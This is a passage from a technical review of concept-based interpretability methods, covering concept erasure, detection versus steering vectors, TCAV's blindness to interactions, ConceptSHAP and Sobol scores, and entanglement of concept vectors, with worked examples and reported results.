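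Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real text classifiers. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained the classifier only on examples that did not differ in whether they contained negation words, so it had no reason to use negation. They then applied the removal procedure from amnesic probing. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Under amnesic probing, this drop would count as evidence that the classifier relied on negation.

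Deleting random directions does not guard against this error, because random directions are not especially likely to carry the correlated concept. A second control by Elazar and colleagues helps somewhat. They gave BERT the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its final layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

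LEACE removes fewer dimensions, but it does not solve the problem of correlated concepts. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-rays in which 88% of the patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. A linear score that detects collapsed lungs and does not respond to tubes still has a higher average for patients with tubes, because more of them have a collapsed lung. LEACE makes the average of every linear score equal for the two groups, so no such score can remain. After erasure, the activations must either lose the linear signal for collapsed lungs or keep some information about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

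*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposed a removal method that protects the linear signal for the main task. But He and colleagues proved that when the task and the concept are correlated, this method has to leave some information about the concept within the task groups. Their version of LEACE deletes only the differences between patients with and without tubes who share a diagnosis, and it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost under ordinary LEACE. They aimed to protect patients' privacy, but the same comparison would improve a test of reliance if the analyst knows which correlated concept to hold fixed.

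### Detecting a concept and steering with it

A vector that detects a concept well can be poor at making a model express it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering for 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 language models. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

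| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference of means and linear probes were the best at detecting concepts and did equally well, but the linear probe steered less than half as well as difference of means, and prompting steered far better than either. Counting words, which does not use the model's internals, detected concepts almost as well as the best vectors. High detection scores on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence about how a model represents a concept.

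The low scores for sparse autoencoders depend partly on how Wu and colleagues chose the features. When they chose features using labelled examples, detection rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled features with a different supervised procedure. This brought steering close to the score of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters and got 0.615 in the original comparison. A poor steering result can therefore come from picking the wrong feature.

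Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why some vectors steer better than others. They measure a concept by the probability of words that express it, such as "cannot" for refusal. For a small step along a vector, the change in that probability is approximately

*effect = capacity × responsiveness × alignment*

Capacity is how strongly the step changes the model's output. Responsiveness depends on the context and is low when the concept's words have almost no chance of appearing. Alignment is the correlation between the changes in the word scores and the words that express the concept. When it is negative, the vector suppresses its own concept.

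In four language models, difference-of-means vectors had 26% more capacity than linear probes. Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. Steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The best direction for promoting a concept also varied greatly between contexts. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, which means they were more than 78 degrees apart. This is another reason to doubt that one fixed vector represents "more of the concept" in every context.

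### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) combined reading and steering in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* describes the internal representations of emotion concepts they found. There were 171, including curiosity, frustration and desperation, according to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of the study.

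Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that emotion vectors respond to descriptions of characters who show the corresponding emotion. They also track Claude's reaction as a situation described by a user becomes more dangerous. Activity of the positive-emotion vectors correlates with Claude's preferences, and steering with those vectors changes the preferences.

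The steering result shows that Claude's preferences are sensitive to these directions, which a probe cannot establish. It does not show that they are normally necessary for Claude to form a preference. Testing that would require removing them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* accepts that the vectors affect the output but disputes how much they resemble emotions, which in animals also reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions.

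Steering with one vector at a time also does not show how the emotions are related. If the vectors for frustration and desperation share a general "unpleasant" component, either could change Claude's behaviour through that component alone.

### What produces a probe's signal

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) traces which parts of a model make a concept readable by a probe. In one example, a harassment report quotes a toxic message. The model may represent the message as toxic but still predict a harmless next word, such as "removed", so an explanation of that prediction can miss the toxicity.

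They used a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and reproduces part of each layer's computation with a small number of active features. For each text, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token, which may be only part of a word. They then switched off different groups of features. These are the results for two of the four concepts they tested in Gemma 2 2B.

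| Features switched off | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those that affect only the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those that affect only the next word | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those that affect both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, much of the probe's signal came from features that the model's choice of the next word did not depend on. This separation was weaker for truthfulness, where the features used by both the probe and the next-word choice mattered most. In a second model, Llama 3.2 1B, switching off the features that only the truthfulness probe used barely changed the probe's score.

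The model may use information about toxicity even when the next word stays the same, because the test counts only changes to the most likely next word. It would miss a shift in the probabilities of other words or an effect later in the text. The method also cannot find anything the transcoder failed to learn.

The tracing showed some of what the probes had learned to detect. Two features in the first layer carried most of the predictive signal for toxicity. One responded to insults about people's intelligence, and the other to swear words and slurs. The truthfulness probe relied partly on geography, since one of the most informative features responded to the names of cities and countries, probably because many of the false statements in the data put a city in the wrong country.

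## What is lost when concepts are scored one at a time

A network might raise its "zebra" score only when a picture contains both stripes and the shape of a horse. TCAV would produce one score for "striped" and another for "horse-shaped", and neither would show that the network needs both.

### Three kinds of isolation

An analyst can treat concepts in isolation when fitting the vectors, when computing the scores or when interpreting the results.

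Separate fitting means fitting each concept's vector to its own set of examples. The classifier for "striped" is trained on striped pictures and random ones, without labels for which of them also show spots or wheels. Separate scoring, as in TCAV, means computing each concept's score without the other concepts' vectors. Separate interpretation means assuming that the concepts are unrelated, for example by treating their scores as contributions that add up to the whole effect.

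A method can fit concepts separately, score them separately, or assume they are unrelated, and it can do one of these without the others. A relative CAV is fitted to examples of two concepts but gets a single score. A sparse autoencoder learns all its features together, yet researchers often test them one by one. TCAV fits and scores concepts separately but doesn't require them to be unrelated. Many concept bottleneck models assume that they are, because they predict each concept separately from the image, although some newer ones model how the concepts depend on each other.

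Scoring concepts one at a time has practical advantages. An analyst can add "zigzagged" to a finished analysis without changing the score for "striped", whereas in a joint analysis a new concept can change every earlier score. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that people usually have to label examples of each concept by hand, which can cost too much. Fitting "striped" and "wheel" together would also require knowing which of the striped pictures contain wheels. The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of concepts, since *k* concepts make *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 concepts and 6,216 for 112.

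### Why TCAV misses joint effects

Suppose an analyst moves the activations along two concept vectors at once, *v* for "striped" and *w* for "horse-shaped". The sensitivity to the combined step is

*gradient · (v + w) = gradient · v + gradient · w*

If the separate sensitivities are 0.6 and 0.3, the combined sensitivity is 0.9 in every network, whether or not the two concepts reinforce each other. A combined vector therefore adds no information about a joint effect.

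Two hypothetical outputs, the product *c₁ · c₂* and the sum *c₁ + c₂* of two concepts, show what is lost when concepts are scored one at a time. Both concepts are present at strength 1.

| Output | Sensitivity to *c₁* | Sensitivity to *c₂* | Output with both | Output without *c₂* | Mixed second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c₁ · c₂* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *c₁ + c₂* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

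The sensitivities are identical, although only the product needs both concepts. The mixed second derivative, the rate at which the sensitivity to one concept changes as the other increases, distinguishes the product from the sum. The product's sensitivity to *c₁* equals *c₂*, so it rises as *c₂* rises, while the sum's sensitivity to *c₁* is always 1.

An analyst could therefore find the interaction by comparing sensitivities across pictures with different amounts of *c₂*. The TCAV score discards this information because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities. If both concepts are present to some degree in every picture of the class, all the sensitivities are positive and both outputs get scores of 1.

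*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a worse case, the "exclusive or" (XOR), in which the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. The formula *c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂* follows this rule. Suppose half the pictures in the "yes" class contain only *c₁* and the other half only *c₂*. The sensitivity to *c₁* is 1 in the first half and −1 in the second, so its TCAV score is 0.5, as is the score for *c₂*. Because 0.5 is the chance level, the significance test would reject both concepts, although together they determine the answer completely.

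The mixed second derivative is hard to use in practice. Many image classifiers consist mostly of linear steps and ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The class score of such a network is linear in the activations except at the points where a unit switches on or off, so its mixed second derivative is zero almost everywhere, even if two concepts interact strongly over larger distances. A more useful measure switches whole concepts on and off:

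*interaction = output with both − output with only the first − output with only the second + output with neither*

This is 1 for the product and 0 for the sum. The result depends on the scale of the output. The logarithm of *c₁ · c₂* is log *c₁* + log *c₂*, which has no interaction, so two concepts may interact in their effect on a probability but not on a logit.

### Holding the other concepts fixed

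Scoring concepts separately also doesn't show a concept's effect on the class score when the other concepts stay the same. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) directly compares separate and joint scoring. Its method replaces the linear classifier behind a CAV with a neural network that predicts the concept, and uses that network's gradient as the concept's direction for each picture. To score a single concept, the method takes the dot product of this gradient with the gradient of the class score and divides by the squared length of the concept's gradient, which gives the change in the class score per unit of the concept. To score several concepts jointly, it uses a matrix calculation (a pseudo-inverse) on all the concepts' gradients together.

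In one example, the output is *y = x₀ + x₁*, and the two concepts are *c₀ = x₀* and *c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁*.

| | Score for *c₀* | Score for *c₁* |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 1 | 1.1 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 1.09 |
| Jointly | −9 | 10 |

The paper reports 1.01 for the separate score of *c₁*, but its formula gives 1.09. The joint scores come from writing the output in terms of the concepts. Since *x₀ = c₀* and *x₁ = 10(c₁ − c₀)*, the output is *y = −9c₀ + 10c₁*.

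Both rows are correct, but they measure different things. The separate score is the change in *y* under the smallest change to the inputs that raises the concept by 1. For *c₀*, this means raising *x₀* by 1, which raises both *y* and *c₁* by 1. The joint score is the change in *y* when *c₀* rises by 1 and *c₁* stays fixed. Keeping *c₁* fixed requires lowering *x₁* by 10, so *y* falls by 9. An analyst who plans to steer along a single vector needs the separate score, because steering also changes every other concept that the vector affects. The joint score measures what *c₀* contributes apart from *c₁*.

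Joint scores are very sensitive to errors in the concept vectors when the concepts are this similar. The directions of *c₀* and *c₁* are less than 6 degrees apart. If the analyst estimated the 0.1 in *c₁* as 0.05, the joint scores would change to −19 and 20, while the separate score for *c₁* would change only from 1.09 to 1.05. Such errors are likely in practice because concept vectors vary with the examples used to fit them.

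Bai and colleagues tested the separate and joint versions on a network that identifies bird species, using 112 attributes such as bill shape and eye colour as concepts. For each photograph, they ranked the attributes by score and counted how many of the bird's labelled attributes were in the top 30. Separate scoring placed 98.2% of them there, and joint scoring placed 31.5%. Picking 30 attributes at random would find about 27%, so the joint scores were hardly better than chance. Bai and colleagues explain that joint scoring measures each concept's effect relative to the others, which people may find unintuitive. If two concepts matter and one matters slightly more, the joint method may attribute the whole effect to that one.

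However, this test favours separate scoring. The labels list attributes typical of the species, including some that the network may ignore. A method that gave every listed attribute a high score would do very well, even if the network relied on only three of them. The result shows that separate scores match people's descriptions of birds much better, but not which scores describe the network better.

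Joint scoring of this kind also misses interactions. It still uses only first derivatives, so it gives both concepts a score of 1 for *c₁ · c₂* at strength 1, just as it does for the sum.

### Joint effects inside a single score

Some methods count interactions between concepts but combine them with each concept's separate effect. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) cuts photographs into crops and factorizes the crops' activations into a small set of concept vectors, with an amount of each concept for every crop. The factorization fits all the concepts jointly and needs no labels. *CRAFT* then multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network and records how the output varies.

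The importance of a concept is its total Sobol index. This is the variance that remains in the output when every other concept is fixed, averaged over many settings of those other concepts and divided by the total variance. The index includes the concept's own effect and all its interactions, in pairs or larger groups. If *c₁* and *c₂* vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, each has a total index of 0.50 when the output is their sum and 4/7 (about 0.57) when it is their product.

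An analyst can't tell from an index of 0.57 alone how much of it comes from interaction. Adding up the indices of all the concepts shows whether there are any interactions, because the sum is 1 if there are none and more than 1 otherwise. For the product, the sum is about 1.14. But the sum doesn't show which concepts interact. With four concepts, each concept has the same index in *c₁c₂ + c₃c₄* as in *c₁c₃ + c₂c₄*, although different pairs interact.

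In an example from Fel and colleagues, an image classifier mistook a photograph of an astronaut on the moon for a shovel, and CRAFT identified "dirt" and "ski pants" as the two most influential concepts. The prediction may require both concepts, as it might if the classifier had learned from pictures of people clearing snow, or either one may be enough. The two importance scores are consistent with both explanations.

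Fel and colleagues also compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores by adding or removing concepts in order of importance. On more than 100,000 images, the class score changed faster when they ranked the concepts by Sobol index. This is good evidence that the Sobol ranking is better, but not that it is better because it counts interactions. The two methods also differ in the size of the change they make, and Fel and colleagues object to TCAV mainly because gradients are noisy. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applies the same index to text classifiers, so its scores also combine separate and joint effects.

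Yeh and colleagues' ConceptSHAP starts from a completeness score for a whole set of concepts. They reduce each image's activations to its scores on the chosen concepts, train a small network to reconstruct the activations from those scores, and run the rest of the original model on the reconstruction. Completeness is the resulting accuracy above chance divided by the original model's accuracy above chance. It is 1 if the model keeps its original accuracy and 0 if accuracy falls to chance.

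The ConceptSHAP score of a concept is its average contribution to completeness over all the orders in which an analyst could add the concepts. For two concepts, this is

*½ × (completeness of the first alone) + ½ × (completeness of both − completeness of the second alone)*

The scores always add up to the completeness of the full set, and a concept that never helps gets zero. Yet three very different relations can produce the same scores, as these invented cases show.

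| Relation | First alone | Second alone | Both | ConceptSHAP of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the combination helps (XOR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

This problem arises in Yeh and colleagues' analysis of film reviews, which found four concepts that together had a completeness of 0.97. One consisted of harsh words such as "worst" and "awful", and another of milder negative wording such as "not" and "even". Adding phrases typical of the harsh concept to reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases typical of the mild concept lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the mild concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it may detect weakly negative reviews that the harsh concept misses. The two scores can't test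 this hypothesis about how the concepts work together, but the completeness of each subset of the four concepts could. There are only 16 subsets, and ConceptSHAP is defined as an average over their completeness values, so reporting the pairwise interactions as well would take little extra work.

High completeness, like high probe accuracy, does not show that the model relies on the concepts. Yeh and colleagues note in their 2022 review that even a random direction in activation space carries some information about the answer.

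### Measuring pairs

With more than two concepts, the interaction between a pair can depend on which others are present. The usual solution is to average the interaction over the possible sets of other concepts. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula for one such average, the Shapley interaction index, and describes two features as complementary when the index is positive and redundant when it is negative.

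A negative interaction can mean that two features are redundant, but *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that it can also mean that one feature switches the other off. Suppose either stripes or spots alone would raise a score from 0 to 1, and both together also give 1. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Now suppose stripes alone raise the score to 1, spots alone do nothing, and spots cancel the effect of stripes. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1 again. In the second case, spots block stripes and not the reverse, but the interaction doesn't show this direction because it is the same in either order. An analyst needs all four outputs to tell these cases apart.

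Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, avoid the average by searching for two kinds of minimal concept sets. The first kind is sufficient to preserve the prediction when all other concepts are erased. Erasing the second kind changes the prediction. If a minimal sufficient set contains two concepts, neither is enough without the other. If a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction contains two concepts, erasing only one leaves the prediction unchanged because the other can still sustain it. In one group of ship photographs, keeping only "harbour" preserved the prediction, while changing it required erasing both "bay" and "countryside".

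These sets describe the final decision, which can depend on two concepts jointly even if the score behind it is a simple sum. For example, if *c₁* and *c₂* each add 1 to a score and the threshold is 1.5, the decision needs both. The search also relies on the assumption that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original prediction. Canizales and colleagues report evidence for this assumption, but the assumption rules out cases in which one concept blocks another.

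The number of possible sets doubles with each added concept, and the vocabularies contained 150 to 300 concepts, so the search was incomplete. The results also varied greatly with the erasure method. For correctly classified cars in one network, the same search algorithm found an average of about 1,602 minimal erasures per picture with one method, 167 with LEACE and 56 with a third. Some of this difference may come from time limits, since LEACE was slow.

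The most direct measurements of pairwise interactions come from sparse autoencoders. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features for each prompt, removed random combinations of them and recorded how the model's output changed. They then fitted one formula that added up the features' individual effects and another that also had a term for each of the 120 pairs. They tested both on combinations not used for fitting, across three language models and six tasks, such as matching a verb to its subject.

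Individual effects were enough for most purposes, since the formula without pairs already ranked the combinations almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding pairs improved the ranking in all 18 settings and raised the average to 0.996. Pairs mattered much more when Ma and colleagues combined steering directions on a difficult multiple-choice test, where adding them raised the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. There is therefore more reason to measure pairs when steering with several features at once than when only removing features.

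They also report how much of the variation individual effects leave unexplained, which was typically about 2% in one setting, subject-verb agreement in the model Mistral-7B. Such a small share doesn't rule out strong interactions between particular features. Even for an output that is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise, individual effects explain two thirds of the variation. If 14 other features each added 1 to that output, the unexplained share would fall to about 1.7%, although the original two features would still have no effect without each other.

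The amount of interaction also depends on the choice of directions. When Ma and colleagues replaced the features with random mixtures of them, the unexplained share rose in all 18 settings. In the Mistral example, it rose from about 2% to 12%. A hand-made concept vector that mixes several features may therefore interact more with other vectors than a single feature does, but Ma and colleagues did not test such vectors.

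*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports more overlap, in a model of biological cells. The joint effect averaged 0.74 of the sum of the separate effects for two features, and 0.59 for three features from the same biological pathway. Among 5,000 measured effects of feature triplets, 94.1% were smaller than the sum and 0.14% were larger. These figures come from eight triplets. They also conflict less with Ma and colleagues' results than they seem to, because if two features each have an effect of 1 alone and 1.48 together, the ratio is 0.74, but individual effects still explain about 94% of the variation.

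Concepts can also combine earlier, in the activations. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to represent "Starbucks" either as the sum of a "star" part and a "coffee" part or as a separate feature. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds terms for pairs and triples of features. If "star" is active at 2 and "coffee" at 3, their pair term has a strength of 2 × 3 = 6 and can point in a direction that neither feature covers. The strengths of the learned interactions had almost no correlation with how often the features occurred together (0.06), whereas the correlation for the covariance of ordinary features was 0.82. Random noise would also produce a low correlation, but steering along the interaction directions moved the model's output towards the compound meaning, so at least some of the interactions are real. How often two concepts occur together is therefore a poor measure of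 how they combine.

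## When one concept's vector carries another concept

Concepts that often occur together cause problems when the analyst fits the vectors, before any scoring. In an example from *ConceptBasis* (2026), photographs of airplanes usually show sky, so a vector fitted to them can also respond to sky. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2025) calls this entanglement and shows that it can make TCAV scores misleading.

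### What entanglement means

Nicolson and colleagues define the vector *v* for "red" as entangled with "triangle" if

*v · h₁ > v · h₂*

for every activation *h₁* from a picture of triangles and every activation *h₂* from a comparison picture. In other words, the vector for "red" ranks every triangle picture above every comparison picture. This is a strict condition, since a single exception breaks it. In practice, they look at cosine similarities between vectors and at how far the two groups of dot products overlap. The definition also has a direction that cosine similarity lacks. The vector for "red" may respond to triangles even if the vector for "triangle" does not respond to red.

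A concept's TCAV score can be misleading when its vector also carries another concept. Suppose a layer has two activations, the first for redness and the second for triangles, and the network's "triangle" score equals the second, so its gradient is always (0, 1). A clean vector for "red", (1, 0), has a sensitivity of 0. But if most of the red example pictures show triangles, the analyst may get (0.8, 0.6) instead. The sensitivity is then 0.6 for every picture, which gives "red" a TCAV score of 1 even though redness doesn't affect the "triangle" score.

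Entanglement is easy to confuse with correlation in the data and with a network's actual use of both concepts.

| Situation | Where it is found | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | In the pictures | Count how often red things are triangles |
| Entanglement | In the concept vector | See whether the vector for "red" responds to triangles of other colours |
| Use of both concepts | In the network's output | Recolour a triangle and see whether the class score changes |

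Correlation often causes the other two, but it doesn't have to cause either.

### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called Elements to study entanglement under controlled conditions. Each image contains four objects that vary in colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position. The network learns to recognize combinations such as "striped triangles" or "blue circles", and an image can belong to several classes. For the entanglement experiments, the researchers used three colours, four shapes and three textures, and trained a network on each of three versions of the dataset.

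| Version | Rule | Cosine similarity of "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every combination is equally likely | No positive association |
| 2 | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have any colour | Small and positive |
| 3 | Red objects are always triangles, and triangles are always red | Close to that of two vectors for the same concept |

They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In version 1, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In version 2, "red" had a high score too. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of them correctly. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably did not use red and that the high score came from the overlap between the vectors.

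The perfect accuracy shows that the network did not need red, since many of the striped triangles were green or blue, but red could still have had an effect. Every red object in version 2 is a triangle, so treating red as extra evidence for a triangle would never cause an error. Showing the network red striped squares, which never occur in version 2, would be a stronger test of whether red has an effect.

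The overlap may also have come from the example pictures rather than the network. The pictures for "red" contained only red objects in shapes that occur in the dataset, so in version 2 those objects must all have been triangles. A vector fitted to such pictures could point partly towards "triangle" even if the network kept colour and shape completely separate.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes by keeping the network fixed. They trained a skin-lesion classifier on images that never showed a certain microscope artifact. They then pasted the artifact into the images used to analyse the network, varying its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The network could not have learned to associate the artifact with melanoma, yet the importance that a linear probe assigned to the artifact rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the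 total for all concepts and classes. The scores from two kinds of concept vector stayed high and fluctuated. The analyst's choice of images can therefore make a concept the network doesn't use look important.

### Opposites and comparison pictures

In Elements, an object can have only one colour, and the vectors for different colours had negative cosine similarities. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the vector for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green". A positive sensitivity to "red" could therefore mean that the class score rises with red, that it falls with blue, or both.

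Nicolson and colleagues attribute the opposed vectors to the way the network encodes colours, but the fitting method could produce the same pattern. Suppose the network represents three equally common colours by directions of equal length at right angles to each other. The random comparison pictures contain all three colours, so subtracting their mean from the mean of the red pictures gives two thirds of the red direction minus a third each of the green and blue ones. Any two colour vectors calculated this way have a cosine similarity of −0.5, or −0.2 if there are six colours. Nicolson and colleagues also found weaker opposition with six colours. They used trained classifiers instead of differences of means, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows that the vectors can be opposed even when the network's own colour directions are not.

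The choice of comparison pictures mattered even more in a medical example. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognize melanoma and fitted vectors for signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random comparison pictures, the classifiers for these signs were 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Using pictures labelled as lacking the sign instead raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%.

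With the better classifiers, signs with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. "Regular vascular structures" had a zero or negative cosine similarity with every other concept except "irregular vascular structures", for which the similarity was 0.11. This pattern disappeared with random comparison pictures. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the two vectors were similar because they shared comparison pictures, which showed neither kind of structure.

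A simple model supports this explanation. Suppose that visible blood vessels shift the activations by *p*, and that regularity adds *r* while irregularity subtracts it, with *p* and *r* at right angles. Measured from pictures without visible vessels, the two vectors are *p + r* and *p − r*, and their cosine similarity is

*(|p|² − |r|²) ÷ (|p|² + |r|²)*

This is 0.11 if *p* is about 12% longer than *r*. The vectors would then accurately describe regular vessels and irregular vessels, each as opposed to no vessels. An analyst interested in regularity alone should compare regular with irregular vessels directly, as a relative vector does.

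These problems were not visible in the TCAV scores. The scores were mostly consistent across layers, and irregular signs had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of vectors for the medical signs could give meaningful scores. The classifiers in the first set were too inaccurate, and the similarities in the second set suggested that the vectors did not represent the concepts they were labelled with.

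### Layers and positions

A concept vector's meaning also depends on its layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors from different layers consistent if adding the earlier one always changes the later layer's activations in the same way as adding the later one directly. They proved that this is possible only if the computation between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with each step along the earlier vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. For "striped" in a standard image classifier, even a later vector optimized to match the earlier one left some error. Ordinary concept vectors from the two layers had a larger error, though a smaller one than random vectors.

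TCAV scores can therefore disagree between layers. In Elements, moving towards "cross" raised the score for "solid red squares" at one layer and lowered it at the next, although classifiers could detect crosses with over 93% accuracy at both. To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues took the share of layers in which a concept's TCAV score was above the chance level and computed

*consistency = |2 × (share − 0.5)|*

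The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes in the standard image classifier. Agreement was good overall, since choosing the direction by coin flip for each of the eight layers tested in the image classifier would give an average of about 0.27. But 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements and 14% in the image classifier scored 0.5 or less. With eight layers, such a score means that at least two disagreed with the rest, so it is risky to rely on a single layer.

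Vectors can also encode where a concept appears in a picture. Nicolson and colleagues fitted one vector to stripes on the left and another to stripes on the right. The class "striped triangles on the left" had a high TCAV score for the left vector but often no significant score for the right one. Such vectors can help test whether a network treats a concept the same way everywhere in a picture. A vector can also encode location by accident. The melanoma network's vector for "dark borders" mostly responded to the top of the picture, and randomly flipping the example pictures made the vector's classifier more accurate.

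### When a network learns only one of two concepts

Better example pictures cannot separate two concepts if the network never learned to tell them apart. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) studies this problem in the part of a concept bottleneck model that predicts the concepts. A model trained on photographs of birds still predicted features of the bill after the researchers edited the bill out of the picture. It predicted two of these features even when the whole head was missing.

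They then generated pictures of six three-dimensional shapes and varied how often two of them, such as a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat faces), appeared together. They tested the models on pictures in which the shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy for the torus stayed high at every level of correlation in the training pictures, while accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, it fell at lower correlations. The models had apparently learned to recognize the torus and used it to predict the icosphere.

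Because the correlation was exactly 1, nothing in the training data indicated which label belonged to which shape. The outcome varied by pair.

| Pair that always occurred together | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cone and cube | 99.8% | 45.1% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% |

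In some pairs, the model learned one shape and neglected the other, while in others it learned both badly. Accuracy could also fall for a third shape. When cubes and cones always appeared together, accuracy for cylinders fell to 80.7%, although cylinders were not correlated with either. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders normally share visual features, and that the model did not learn these features when it could predict cubes from cones. Training a separate model for each shape brought accuracy for cylinders back to about 99%.

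These failures would not have shown up on an ordinary test set, because it has the same correlations as the training data. Heidemann and colleagues recommend comparing accuracy on pictures that contain both or neither of two concepts with accuracy on pictures that contain only one. In the bird data, the gap was widest for concepts with correlations close to 1 or −1. The check needs pictures with only one of the concepts, which are rare when the correlation is high. For traffic signs, only 18 of 903 concept pairs had enough pictures.

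They also trained models with more weight on pictures that contained only one of the two shapes. At a correlation of 0.88, this raised accuracy for the icosphere from 93.4% to 97.0%. At 0.94, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 80.6%, still well below the accuracy without correlation. The method can't help at a correlation of 1, because no pictures contain only one of the shapes.

### Separating concepts during training

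Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, change the network so that each chosen concept gets its own axis. They replace one of its normalization layers with a module that first whitens the activations, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. The module then rotates them so that the example pictures of each concept lie as far as possible along that concept's axis. Training alternates between the network's normal task and this alignment. The whitening is essential because, as *ConceptBasis* points out, a rotation preserves all angles and so cannot reduce the overlap between directions.

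One more pass through the training data was enough to separate the concepts in a network that had already been trained. On a large collection of photographs of places, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all four networks that Chen and colleagues tested. The average cosine similarity between activations for pictures of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. It stayed at about 0.74 when a network was just trained to classify the concepts in addition to its main task, so a network can detect concepts well without representing them in separate directions.

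The main drawback is that the analyst explains a modified network. An analyst who wants to know whether an existing network confuses airplanes with sky can't find out by changing how it represents them.

Axes can also carry other concepts even after whitening makes them uncorrelated with one another. When Chen and colleagues whitened an early layer, the pictures furthest along the "airplane" axis generally showed white or grey objects on a blue background. At deeper layers, a photograph of a sunset ranked higher on that axis, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may use sky to detect airplanes.

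### Separating vectors after training

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, leave the network alone and adjust only the vectors. They fit the vectors for all the concepts together and minimize

*total loss = fitting loss + α × overlap penalty*

The penalty is zero when all the vectors are at right angles to each other, and *α* sets its weight. The penalty can also count chosen pairs more heavily.

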